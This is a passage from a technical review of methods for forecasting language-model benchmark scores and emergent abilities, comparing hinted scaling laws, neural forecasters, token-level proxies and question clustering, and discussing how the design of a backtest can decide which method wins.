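The hinted law has six parameters and the baseline has two, so extra flexibility might partly explain its better forecasts. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran a control that makes this unlikely. In this control, called answer mixing, they substitute the correct answer for the model's output with probability H, so a model with unhinted accuracy a scores H + (1 − H) · a. All models with zero unhinted accuracy then have the same score at any given H. The same six-parameter law forecast very badly when fitted to these scores.

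The researchers also prove a general version of this result. If a hinted score is a fixed function of the unhinted score, hints can't improve the best possible forecast, because the forecaster could have calculated the hinted scores from the unhinted ones. Hints can only help if they produce different scores for models that score the same without them.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also treated pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, as a kind of hint, with H = log₂k. Like sampling until success, it doesn't give the model any part of a solution. Its forecasts were generally more accurate than the sigmoid's but less accurate than the average of masking and truncation. So extra attempts alone provide some of the gain, and worked solutions add more.

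The sigmoid's worst result, an 88-point miss on Qwen2.5's AIME score, makes the baseline look worse than it had to. A forecast of no change would have missed by about 11 points. In a separate experiment on ranking models, van Adrichem and colleagues measured the two smallest Qwen2.5 models much more precisely, with 4,096 attempts at each problem, and found scores of 0.175% and 0.665%. A two-parameter sigmoid through those scores forecasts about 20% for the largest model, roughly 8 points too high, so noise in the tiny scores used for the original fit probably caused most of the 88-point miss.

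Extra attempts would not have fixed the sigmoid forecast on Delphi, because the small models' unhinted scores were flat, and measuring them more precisely would not have shown where the flat stretch ends. Each training run already had 64 unhinted attempts at each of 256 problems, enough to measure a score of 1% to within about a tenth of a point. The comparison was still unequal, since the masking and truncation forecasts together used roughly ten times that many additional attempts.

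### What hinting requires

Every problem needs a correct worked solution. GSM8K comes with them, but van Adrichem and colleagues had to generate them for AIME and HLE with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept only solutions with the right answer, then had a model remove the answer from each one. They kept 176 of the 2,500 questions in HLE, leaving out those with images or multiple-choice answers and those for which they couldn't generate a correct solution. The HLE forecasts therefore cover only questions that some existing model can solve.

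A developer at the frontier could still use the method on problems with solutions written by people. It can't help with problems that neither people nor models have solved, which are some of the most important ones for forecasting new abilities. The researchers also expect it to become harder to build benchmarks that have verified, readable solutions and that strong models haven't already mastered.

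Logit mixing also requires a teacher that divides text into the same fragments as the small models, and many model families have no suitable outside teacher. When the researchers used the second-largest model in a family as the teacher, smaller Qwen2.5 models sometimes outscored larger ones at the same hint level. The smaller models' logits differed less between fragments, so the teacher's logits more often determined which fragment was chosen. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely fixed this and reduced the error for the largest Qwen2.5 model from 6.4 points to 4.8. But the researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem and describe it only as a possible fix.

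The choice of cases also favoured hinting. The main results cover combinations in which some but not all models are at the floor, so performance does rise, but unhinted scores are little help in predicting it. An appendix plots forecasts for the three other combinations but doesn't list their errors. The smallest Qwen3 model already scores 13% on AIME, which gives an ordinary sigmoid some signal to fit.

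The other two, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on HLE, stay near the floor. All the Qwen2.5 models score between 2.1% and 3.2%, and all the Gemma-3 models between 2.0% and 3.6%. These are good tests for false alarms, because the right forecast is no rise. The median error of 4.3 points describes forecasts for cases where scores rose, and a safety team would also need to know the error for cases where they didn't.

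Only the Delphi models were trained specifically to study scaling. The other families use different training recipes for different sizes, and van Adrichem and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from this. Hints can also help some families more than others, so the same hint can't be equivalent to a fixed amount of compute across families. In the ranking experiment, which mixed several families, masking changed the order of the models on AIME so much that one hinted attempt per problem ranked them no better than one unhinted attempt. Truncation preserved the order better.

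### NeuNeu and the losses behind the average

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), a separate team from PassUntil's Hu and Liu, looked for extra signal in ordinary text instead of worked solutions. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, they trained a neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast how a model's benchmark scores will change during the rest of its training. Lourie, Hu and Cho had found that most tasks don't follow a simple curve from loss to accuracy, and they then helped develop this method, which doesn't assume a curve.

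The network takes as input the history of the model's accuracy on a task so far and the probability the model gives to the correct next token at each of 256,000 positions in a sample of web text. The probabilities carry the same information as the token-level losses, since a probability p corresponds to a loss of −ln p.

An average can hide a lot of this information. A model that gives two fragments probabilities of 90% and 10% has the same average loss, 1.2, as a model that gives each of them 30%. Only the first model has nearly mastered one of the fragments, and this difference might help forecast what each model will learn next.

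Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 runs from the DataDecide collection, covering six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, on 24 data mixtures. They held out all the runs on the remaining mixture, C4, for testing. They also tested NeuNeu on tasks that were not in its training data and on other model families, including models more than ten times larger than any it was trained on.

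In the standard test, the forecaster predicts the accuracy of later checkpoints from the first 20% of a run. NeuNeu's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, 44% lower than the 3.56 points for a logistic curve that predicts accuracy from average loss. NeuNeu also correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score in 77% of pairs, compared with 64% for the logistic curve.

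### How much the individual losses add

Hu and colleagues retrained the network with parts of its input missing. When given only the accuracy history, it achieved about 90% of the full network's reduction in error. Adding the average loss gave no further benefit, but adding the individual losses gave the remaining 10%, or about 0.16 points.

This is one of the few direct tests of what a forecaster loses by averaging. The individual losses helped where their average did not, so averaging discards useful information. But the gain was small compared with that from the run's own accuracy history. The losses also come from general web text, not from the benchmark's questions, so the test provides little evidence about whether separating the questions helps.

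The logistic baseline also used different information from NeuNeu. Hu and colleagues fitted one curve per task to the training runs, then applied it to the test run's actual losses, including those after the first 20%. That gave the baseline an advantage no real forecaster would have. But it didn't use the test run's early accuracy. If a run was already three points better on a task than predicted from its loss, NeuNeu could account for this using the run's history, and the logistic curve couldn't. Part of the 90% therefore comes from using the run's earlier scores, not from replacing the curve with a neural network.

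Data from similar runs probably helps too. LC-PFN, a general-purpose network for extending learning curves, was trained on artificial curves. It was given the same first 20% of each run as NeuNeu but had much larger errors. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used NeuNeu's 20% test on language models that forecast training curves. Giving these models data from related runs cut their error on loss curves by 39%. A developer with records of many similar runs may be able to forecast well without any new kind of measurement.

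NeuNeu's tests provide little evidence about emergence. Going from 20% of a training run to its end multiplies compute by only five and doesn't change the model's size. The network can make forecasts for a larger model, but only after someone has partly trained it.

The tasks are also unsuitable because all 66 are classification tasks from the suite that DataDecide used, whose benchmarks Magnusson and colleagues chose to suit small models. Nine of DataDecide's ten benchmarks plus the 57 subjects of MMLU make 66, and if Hu and colleagues counted that way, MMLU dominates the average error. They acknowledge that tasks with free-form answers may behave differently. Those tasks include emergent ones such as three-digit addition.

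### Token-level measurements on worked solutions

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses token-level measurements on text relevant to the benchmark. The researchers run a model over an expert's worked solution without having it generate any text. At each position, they record measures such as the model's uncertainty and whether the expert's next token is among its five most likely predictions. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the positions gives 80 possible proxies for accuracy, including the ordinary average loss on the solution.

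They tested the proxies on one training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, they chose a proxy using early checkpoints, fitted its relationship to accuracy over the first 80,000 training steps, and forecast the score at 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on the loss on general web text and 5.5 for a sigmoid in the logarithm of training steps.

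The proxies had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks, and their lower average error comes mainly from avoiding large misses. The sigmoid was almost exactly right on OpenBookQA but was off by 12.9 points on CommonsenseQA, where the proxy was off by 0.4. Patel and colleagues changed both the text and the measure, so their comparison with general loss doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using relevant solutions and how much from using more than the average loss.

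Patel and colleagues also extrapolated proxies on six harder benchmarks, including AIME and olympiad programming, to about four times the compute used in the fit. The proxies followed smooth curves, with errors of about 3% of their range over training. But they did not convert those forecasts into accuracy on the hard benchmarks, and they have not tested whether the curves hold from one model size to another. The two-step Delphi forecast failed at that conversion when its small models scored no higher than the floor.

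## How the advantage changes with extrapolation distance

The tests so far extrapolate over very different distances. PassUntil forecast the performance of a model with about 2.5 times the compute of the largest fitted model, while the hinted forecasts for Delphi extrapolated by factors of up to 5,600. A 3-point error is much more impressive at the longer distance, so comparing the tests requires a common scale.

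### A common scale

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. If developers increase both in the same proportion, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. The two largest PassUntil models have 1.5 and 2.4 billion parameters, so their compute differs by a factor of (2.4/1.5)², or roughly 2.5.

For COD, Xu and colleagues list the operations per word fragment and the number of fragments, and their products give the factor of 27:

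12-billion-parameter model: 91.6 × 10⁹ × 1,544 × 10⁹ = 1.41 × 10²³ FLOPs

70-billion-parameter model: 475.1 × 10⁹ × 8,012 × 10⁹ = 3.81 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

Squaring the ratio of the parameter counts would have given 32, which is too high because the smaller model uses more operations per parameter for each fragment (7.6, compared with 6.9 for the larger model).

The table orders the main tests by extrapolation distance and gives errors in percentage points. A "finer method" is any method that uses more than the benchmark's overall score.

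| Test | Largest fitted model | Held-out model | Compute ratio | Fitted models at the floor? | Finer method | Single curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PassUntil, average of four tests | 1.5 billion parameters | 2.4 billion | 2.5 | Nearly, on two of the four | 0.05 (one curve per problem) | 0.4 |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues, Delphi on GSM8K | 10²² FLOPs | 10²³ FLOPs | 10 | All but the largest | 3.3 (hints, average over nine cutoffs) | 12 |
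| Wu and Lo, three benchmarks | 10²²·⁵ to 10²³·³ FLOPs | Up to about 10²⁴ FLOPs | Up to 5, 16 and 30 | Yes | Plots only | Plots only |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues, Qwen2.5 on AIME | 1.5 billion parameters | 32 billion | 21 in parameters | Nearly | 3.0 (hints) | 88 |
| Xu and colleagues, eight benchmarks | 12 billion parameters | 70 billion | 27 | No, for the items kept | 2.65 (clusters), 1.55 with the anchor | 3.10 |
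| Van Adrichem and colleagues, Delphi on GSM8K | 10²⁰ FLOPs | 10²³ FLOPs | 1,000 | Yes | Under 3 (hints) | 13 |
| OpenAI, HumanEval | At most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute | GPT-4 | At least 1,000 | No, for the problems kept | Plot of one bucket | None |
| Truong and colleagues, ten benchmarks | Several sizes | 1 billion parameters | Varied | Mostly no | Rankings only | Rankings only |

The compute ratio does not predict the single curve's error well. On Delphi, the curve missed by 12 points when extrapolating over a factor of 10 in compute, while on ByteDance's models it missed by 3 points over a factor of 27. PassUntil's errors look tiny partly because the held-out model scored below 6% on all four tests.

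### Why error grows with distance

Suppose a forecaster converts scores to log-odds and fits a straight line by least squares. If each fitted value has an independent random error with variance σ², the variance of the forecast at log compute x is

σ² · [1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx], where Sxx = Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of fitted models and x̄ is their average log compute. The 1/n term comes from uncertainty about the line's height. The other term comes from uncertainty about its slope, and it grows as the forecaster extends the line further.

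With fitted models at x = −1, 0 and 1, n is 3, x̄ is 0 and Sxx is 2. At x = 2, ten times the compute of the largest fitted model, the standard error is σ√(1/3 + 4/2), or 1.5σ. At x = 3, it is σ√(1/3 + 9/2), or 2.2σ.

The range of the fitted models matters as well as the distance to the target. If the three models were at x = −3, −1 and 1, the standard error at x = 3 would again be 1.5σ, even though the extrapolation distance is still 100. A series of small models spanning four orders of magnitude can support a longer extrapolation than one spanning two, provided the smallest models still carry some signal.

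The formula covers only chance errors. A curve of the wrong shape adds a bias, and that bias doesn't have to keep growing. On the imaginary benchmark of easy and hard items, the single sigmoid fitted to the three small models is too high at every distance:

| Extrapolation distance | True score | Single sigmoid | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 76% | 26 points |
| 100 | 56% | 92% | 36 points |
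| 1,000 | 75% | 98% | 23 points |
| 10,000 | 94% | 99% | 5 points |

Splitting the benchmark is most useful here at a distance of about 100, where the models have mastered the easy items but can't yet do the hard ones. Much further out, the benchmark is nearly saturated, so almost any rising curve gets close to the right answer. There is therefore no general reason to expect a question-level method's advantage to grow steadily with distance.

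### Why the floor can matter more

The example above treats σ as a constant, but a score near zero has much noisier log-odds than a score in the middle of the range. If a model makes m attempts in total and succeeds at a rate p, the standard error of its log-odds is about

1 / √(m · p(1 − p))

With 600 attempts, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.08 at a score of 50% and 0.58 at a score of 0.5%. In the three-model example, a tenfold extrapolation from scores around 0.5% is therefore much less reliable than a hundredfold extrapolation from scores around 50%. Its standard error is 1.5 × 0.58, or about 0.9, compared with 2.2 × 0.08, or 0.18. If the log-odds rise by 1 for each tenfold increase in compute, an error of 0.9 misplaces the curve by a factor of nearly 8 in compute, and an error of 0.18 by a factor of 1.5.

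That calculation still assumes, in the weak models' favor, that a score of 0.5% reflects the ability in question and not lucky answers.

COD's weak and strong forecasts extrapolate over about the same distance. Xu and colleagues describe its forecasts as unsatisfactory for targets of around 10 billion parameters when the fitted models have at most about 2 billion. By their training figures, going from the 1.9-billion-parameter model to the 7- or 12-billion-parameter one multiplies compute by 11 or 31. The successful forecast for the 70-billion-parameter model covered a 27-fold increase in compute.

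Some of the difference comes from having fewer models to fit. For a straight line fitted to ByteDance's eight small models, the formula gives a standard error of 1.1σ at the 70-billion-parameter model. For a line fitted to the six smallest, it gives 1.3σ at 7 billion parameters and 1.6σ at 12 billion. COD doesn't fit straight lines, so this is only a rough guide, but an increase of 20% to 45% seems too small to turn a good method into a poor one. Xu and colleagues' explanation, that too many items are still at or near the floor, is more convincing.

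For the Delphi models, raising the cutoff from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs barely reduced the sigmoid's error, because nearly all the added models were still on the flat part of the curve. Every model below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%. A two-parameter sigmoid can't stay flat over three orders of magnitude and then rise quickly, so the flat scores probably kept its slope low even after the fit included the 10²²-FLOP model.

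The sigmoid's forecast switched from too low to too high at the longest distance, where the curve was fitted to the three smallest compute budgets, 5,600 times below the target. This would be expected if chance differences between tiny scores determined the slope.

### Moving the cutoff within one set of models

Tests differ in their models, benchmarks and scoring as well as in extrapolation distance, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of distance. Moving only the cutoff, with the same models and benchmark, shows that effect more clearly.

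Van Adrichem and colleagues varied the extrapolation distance for logit mixing by fitting the Delphi models at nine successive cutoffs. The error was largest, at 6.6 points, when the target had about 3,300 times the compute of the largest fitted model (0.03% of the target's compute). The forecast was stable once that ratio was about 500 or less (0.2% or more). The largest error apparently didn't come from the longest extrapolation, since the three smallest budgets are 5,600 times below the target. But with only one target model, which of two neighbouring cutoffs has the larger error could easily be due to chance.

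The hinted forecast therefore became stable when the largest fitted model used only about one-fiftieth of 10²² FLOPs, the compute at which unhinted scores begin to rise. Its advantage over the sigmoid was at least 10 points at a distance of 1,000. At a distance of 10, the advantage was about 9 points if the hinted forecast's error there was close to its average of 3.3. So on this benchmark, the advantage hardly depended on distance as long as the unhinted scores stayed flat.

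This result also relies on the extra training runs, which reduce σ and therefore cut chance errors by the same factor at every distance.

The shifted cutoffs in Slice-and-Sandwich lengthen the extrapolation by factors of only 1.6 and 2.5. Performance did not decline steadily with distance in these tests, since the one outright failure came at the middle cutoff. Wu and Lo leave open how far below the rise the cutoff can be set and still allow a confident forecast.

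Experiments on choosing training data cover a far wider range of extrapolation distances, but they measure only whether the forecaster ranks the data mixtures correctly. Magnusson and colleagues found that the share of correctly ordered pairs rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute spent on the small models, so each tenfold reduction in distance raises that share by a similar amount.

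The results behind that average differ greatly between benchmarks. On ARC Easy, small experiments gave consistently useful rankings with 100,000 times less compute than the target. On BoolQ, the rankings were no better than trivial until the researchers used partly trained versions of the target models. Their models stayed near the floor on BoolQ, so closeness to the floor again explains more of the difference than the compute ratio does.

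Truong and colleagues also compared item response models with aggregate fits on these data, setting the cutoff at different shares of the target's compute. They draw conclusions about which method does better on which benchmarks, but not about how the gap between the methods changes with extrapolation distance.

Better measurement can keep rankings useful over a longer extrapolation distance. Patel and colleagues used models of 4 to 90 million parameters to predict how the same 25 data mixtures would rank at 1 billion parameters. Their token-level measures on expert solutions ranked the mixtures as well as direct benchmark scores did with roughly 10,000 times as much compute. The gain came from using a better measure, not from fitting questions separately.

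### When the rise is already visible

Where the fitted models sit relative to the rise in benchmark scores is a better guide to the advantage of question-level methods than the ratio of the target model's compute to theirs. Forecasting is easiest when at least some fitted models score clearly above the floor. A single curve fitted to whole-benchmark scores does well in this case, with average errors of 2.0 points in Krajewski and colleagues' test and 3.10 on ByteDance's models.

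Clustering the questions reduced that second error by about half a point without the anchor and by 1.55 points with it. These gains are useful to a developer who wants an exact score, but a safety team could probably manage without them. PassUntil's separate curves also did better than its aggregate fit on HumanEval, over a much shorter extrapolation distance.

How this advantage changes beyond a factor of 27 is unknown, because OpenAI did not compare its longer forecast for GPT-4 with a single curve fitted to whole-benchmark scores. Xu and colleagues also did not report how COD's lead changes as the cutoff moves.

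### When the rise is just ahead

At this distance, every model used in the fit scores at or near the floor, but scores begin to rise within about a factor of ten in compute. Slice-and-Sandwich is the only question-level method designed for this case, and its cutoffs are 0 to 0.4 units of log compute below the visible rise. It usually beat the sigmoid, but we don't know by how many points.

A single curve can sometimes still work in this situation if its input is a better predictor than compute. Ruan and colleagues showed this for the questions in Persian, using model capability as the input. Wu and Lo tested their own method on the same questions but compared it only with a plain sigmoid.

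COD does poorly when scores are near the floor. Xu and colleagues recommend PassUntil instead, which is reasonable because clustering might blur the signal from a few successes on an item. But none of PassUntil's tests near the floor tracked an ability as it improved.

### When the rise is far ahead

The remaining case, where the rise is more than a factor of ten beyond the largest fitted model, matters most to a safety team. The clearest example is the Delphi forecast from 10²⁰ FLOPs. The unhinted score stays at the floor until about 100 times that compute, and the target is at about 1,000 times. Hints still reduced the error by at least 10 points.

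This is the largest measured advantage of any finer-grained method over a single curve, excluding the Qwen2.5 test, which had a noisy baseline. But it comes from one benchmark and one large model.

There is no comparable evidence for methods that model questions separately. OpenAI and ByteDance set aside the items their small models couldn't solve, PassUntil's test covered too short a distance, and item response models can't reliably estimate the difficulty of unsolved questions. The Delphi models are openly available, so researchers could run these methods at the same nine cutoffs and compare them directly with hinting.

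## How the choice of test can decide the winner

Running every method on the Delphi models would make the results easier to compare, but researchers would still have to choose the cutoffs, the benchmarks, the baseline and how to summarise the errors. Each choice can favour one method. Researchers usually design a backtest after the larger models' scores are public, so they can bias it without meaning to.

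### Where to put the cutoff

Raising the cutoff by one model changed the sigmoid's forecast for the largest GPT-3 from 1.7% to 99.9%. The model's actual addition score was 80.4%. If a question-level method had forecast 55% both times, its error would have been 53 points smaller than the sigmoid's at the first cutoff and 6 points larger at the second. A paper that used only one of these cutoffs could therefore accurately report either method as the winner, depending on which cutoff it used.

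Wu and Lo set their cutoffs by hand just below the point where scores visibly rise, which is where a sigmoid fitted to whole-benchmark scores is weakest. Krajewski and colleagues, by contrast, fitted only models that scored above the floor. That choice suits a single curve and leaves little for a question-level method to improve.

Splitting the models by score creates a different problem, because the highest scores usually include some good luck and even a sound forecast will tend to fall below them. Ruan and colleagues split by score on two benchmarks of AI agents because developers hadn't published the training compute of models such as GPT-4. They held out the top-scoring 10% of models on each benchmark.

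Researchers can avoid these problems by placing cutoffs at fixed fractions of the target's compute, such as a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth, and reporting results for all of them.

### Benchmarks known to jump

Suppose that every benchmark score either rises to 50% or stays at 2%, and that one forecaster always predicts the rise while another always predicts no change. If the test includes only benchmarks that rose, the first forecaster is always right and the second always misses by 48 points. If only one benchmark in four rose, the first misses by 36 points on average and the second by 12. Neither forecaster can tell which benchmarks will rise, so the mix of benchmarks decides which one wins.

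Most tests of emergence forecasts use benchmarks on which scores rose. Ruan and colleagues took their four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, Wu and Lo published forecasts only for benchmarks with a jump, and van Adrichem and colleagues left model families whose scores stayed at the floor out of their main results. A method that predicts rises that never happen would lose little or nothing in these tests.

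A benchmark famous for its sudden jump gives away the answer to a forecasting test, and researchers who test language models as forecasters of news events have met the same problem. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call it logical leakage in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Their example is a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and so that answer could not yet have been confirmed. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in a similar way.

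The choice of benchmarks can also favour curves fitted to whole-benchmark scores, which forecast best when questions range evenly from easy to hard or when the target is an average over many tasks.

### A weak baseline

A single curve can lose because of how it was set up for the comparison. The curve compared with the hinted scaling law had too few parameters, the one compared with Slice-and-Sandwich used a coarser metric, and the one compared with COD had less data. A better-equipped curve won't always do better, as Xu and colleagues found with one fitted to pass rates, but the only way to find out is to run the comparison.

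Too many parameters can also weaken a baseline. The two-step aggregate fit that Truong and colleagues use has seven constants, three to predict loss from compute and four to predict the score from loss. Their item response method fits only two for each new series of models. They note that the sigmoid in the second step is sensitive to its starting values, so a different fitting procedure could have made the baseline stronger or weaker.

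Readers often can't check how carefully researchers fitted a baseline. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 described their curve-fitting methods, and only 19 shared analysis code.

These details can change a conclusion. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that developers should use about 5.5 times as much training text for a model ten times larger. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the figure at about ten times as much. According to Li and colleagues, later work traced most of the disagreement to the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training step), other training settings and how the researchers counted parameters. The two groups disagreed even though both were fitting loss, which is much more regular than benchmark scores.

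### Choosing the best variant

Suppose a researcher tries five variants of a method on the same held-out model. The variants are equally good, but chance moves each one's measured error up or down by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The researcher then reports the variant with the smallest error. Its expected advantage over the average variant is

∫ 5x · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁴ dx ≈ 1.16 points

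Here φ is the density of the standard bell curve, Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x, and the integral runs over all x. The reported variant looks 1.16 points better than average, but it will do no better than the others on the next model. With ten variants, the expected advantage would be 1.54 points.

Variants of one method usually share data and most of their steps, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the best variant's apparent advantage. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, that advantage is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the best of five would still look 0.82 points better than average.

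An advantage of this size matters in the ByteDance test, where COD beats the single curve by 1.55 points. Xu and colleagues published errors on the 70-billion-parameter model for 14 versions of COD, including the final one. They varied the clustering algorithm, the curve, the rules for discarding clusters, the anchor and the mapping to the full benchmark. Publishing these results is good practice and doesn't mean they picked the final version by its error. But that error is a fair measure of how well COD forecasts only if they chose the version before seeing the target model's scores.

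The five clustering algorithms had average errors of 1.55 to 3.44 points, with a mean of 2.68 and a standard deviation of 0.72. The algorithm used in COD had the lowest error, 1.13 points below the mean. If the five were equally good and differed only by chance, we would still expect the best one to beat the mean by 0.8 to 0.9 points. Most of its apparent advantage could therefore come from picking the best of five results.

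The same problem arises when researchers rank many forecasters. Paleka and colleagues call it a winner's curse, because the top forecaster probably owes part of its position to luck. They propose testing on several separate periods, changing both the date of the forecast and the period it covers. For scaling forecasts, researchers could choose the curve and the clustering algorithm using one held-out model and report the error on another.

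### Summing up the errors

On ByteDance's mixture-of-experts model, the better method depends on how we sum up the errors over seven benchmarks.

| Summary | Single exponential | COD |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 3.95 | 3.11 |
| Median error | 2.75 | 1.72 |
| Largest error | 7.86 | 8.11 |
| Benchmarks with the smaller error | 4 | 3 |

COD has the lower mean and median error, but the single curve has the lower maximum error and is more accurate on more benchmarks. COD's lower mean depends on one benchmark, AGIEval. A developer who cares about typical accuracy might prefer COD, but has little reason to if the priority is avoiding a large error. Wu and Lo give their results only as plots, which don't allow even this much comparison.

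The choice of held-out models to score also affects the result. When Pimpale and colleagues scored forecasts on all the newer models, a sigmoid in release date had a root-mean-square error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for a sigmoid in compute. When they fitted and scored only frontier models, the errors were 12.5 and 11.9, so the gap shrank from 4.4 points to 0.6.

With only one held-out model, luck can decide the result. For example, on the agent benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues used, their method had an error of about 1.5 points on AgentBench, where they held out GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 6 points on AgentBoard, where they held out only GPT-4. It is unclear from these figures whether AgentBoard is harder to forecast or GPT-4 happened to do unusually well or badly on it.

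Random variation between training runs also limits how accurate any forecast can be. If the target model's score had a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, as in some of Magnusson and colleagues' experiments, a perfect forecast of its average score would still miss a single run's score by 1.6 points on average. Larger models may vary less, but a half-point difference in error between two methods on one target is weak evidence that one is better.

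### How information about the target gets in

A forecaster can keep the held-out scores out of the curve fit and still use information from models at or above the target's level. The main routes are:

- Item difficulty estimated with models as large as the target. Truong and colleagues sorted questions into easy and hard by their average over all checkpoints, including those of the 1-billion-parameter target size. At each cutoff, researchers should estimate difficulty again using only the models below it.
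- Outside anchor models, such as Qwen2-72B in COD. Researchers should also report the error without the anchor.
- Solutions written by stronger models, such as those van Adrichem and colleagues used for AIME and HLE. They reveal that the questions are within a model's reach, which solutions written by people don't.
- Test questions in the training data. A model that has seen the questions may score higher for reasons unrelated to compute. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for this. Researchers can reduce the risk by using questions written after the developers collected the training data.

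Even routine data preparation can leak information about the held-out models into a forecast. To prevent this, Ruan and colleagues used only the models below the cutoff to estimate the weights in their capability measure and to fill in missing scores. Pimpale and colleagues likewise recalculated their weights for each cutoff.

A researcher's knowledge of the results is harder to control. Someone who knows that scores jumped may choose a curve that rises, as Wu and Lo did with their polynomials. Deleting the held-out scores from the dataset wouldn't have prevented that choice.

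### Is the difference larger than chance?

Economists often compare two forecasting methods with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each forecast, the researcher subtracts one method's loss, such as its absolute error, from the other's. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / SE(d̄)

where d̄ is the average difference and SE(d̄) is its standard error. When the forecasts form a time series, the standard error has to allow for correlation between neighbouring differences.

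We can apply a simple version of the test to ByteDance's 70-billion-parameter model. With the anchor, COD's average error over eight benchmarks is 1.54 points lower than the single exponential's, before rounding the two averages. The standard error of this difference is 0.71, so the statistic is 2.2. The original test assumes a large sample, so any value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With eight differences, the appropriate threshold is about 2.36, and the statistic is just below it.

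Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the eight benchmarks as independent when all eight differences come from one target model and the same small models. If the 70-billion-parameter model is slightly better than its compute suggests, that could help the same method on most of the benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.3 between the differences, the standard error would be about 1.5 points and the statistic about 1. Such a correlation can't be estimated from the eight differences, because a shift they all share looks the same as a real advantage for one method.

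Testing from successive cutoffs produces more forecasts, but they are not all independent. In the expanding window that Pimpale and colleagues used, each forecast has new targets, although the sets used for fitting overlap. The 19 forecasts by van Adrichem and colleagues share only five targets. Even if one method had the smaller error on all five, the result could be chance, because one or other of two equally good methods would do this 1 time in 16.

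### Recording forecasts in advance

Recording a forecast before the result exists prevents many of these problems, because nobody can adjust the cutoff or the curve to fit the score. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024, promised to check them after four months, and scored them on the new models released by 1 September. They registered formulas instead of scores because their method needs each new model's results on other benchmarks. OpenAI and Marin recorded forecasts for particular models before training finished, which is a stricter test.

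Whoever registers a forecast also has to specify how to measure the result. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for the beginning of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. They forecast 54% for agents using a simple set of tools and instructions, and 87% for the best available setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored about 33% with their simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. If they had forecast a single number without naming the setup, almost any result could have counted as a success.

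Registering forecasts in advance is slow, though, and each new model gives only one result per benchmark. Someone could also register many forecasts and publicise only the successful ones, which would bring back the best-of-five problem. None of these registered forecasts compared a question-level method with a single curve.

### A fair test

A fair test would start with a public plan that fixes the code, benchmarks, cutoffs and error measures before anyone fits a curve. Researchers would tune every method on one set of target models and score it on another. The Delphi models are a good place to start, but the test would also need other model families.

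At every cutoff, the researchers would fit four forecasts, combining two metrics with two structures. The errors in this table are invented.

| | Accuracy | Continuous metric |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate fit | 12 points | 6 points |
| Item-level decomposition | 11 points | 4 points |

In the table, changing the metric reduces the error by 6 or 7 points, while modelling items separately reduces it by 1 or 2. A study that compared only the top-left forecast with the bottom-right one would find an 8-point gain and might attribute all of it to modelling items separately.

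All four forecasts are needed because the effect of one change can depend on the other. On the imaginary benchmark of easy and hard items, only the forecast that combined grouping with repeated attempts located the second rise. Truong and colleagues come closest to this design, but their aggregate and item response fits also differ in whether they predict loss first. Truong and colleagues also score only rankings.

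A fair comparison requires both forecasts in a column to use the same attempts or probabilities from the same models. The aggregate fit should have the same upper and lower limits as the item curves, and neither method should get an anchor that the other can't use. Repeated attempts cost money, so the researchers should also report how much computation each method needed.

The test should include some benchmarks on which scores stay flat up to the largest held-out model. Before the test, the researchers would define a false alarm, for example as a forecast rise of more than 10 points when the actual score stays within 2 points of the floor. They would need many flat benchmarks, because a method that raises no false alarms on two of them could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 78% (the 95% upper limit). With no false alarms on 30 independent flat benchmarks, that limit falls to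 about 10%.

The researchers would report vertical error at every held-out model. Where scores did rise, they would also report horizontal error, using the same rule to locate the emergence point in the forecast and in the data. That point could be the log10 compute at which the score first passes the floor by 5 points. If the held-out models were no more than a factor of three apart in compute, the researchers could locate it to within half a unit. A forecast that never rises when the score does has no finite horizontal error, so they would count it as a missed rise.

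Finally, the researchers would estimate uncertainty by resampling whole model families, because models from one family share data, training methods and sometimes patterns of guessing. They would repeatedly draw families at random with replacement, each time drawing as many as they started with, and rerun the comparison on each collection. The spread of the results would show how much the winner depends on which families were in the test. With four families, there are only 35 different collections to draw, so the estimate would be rough. Testing a fifth family would probably improve the estimate more than testing the same four on extra benchmarks.
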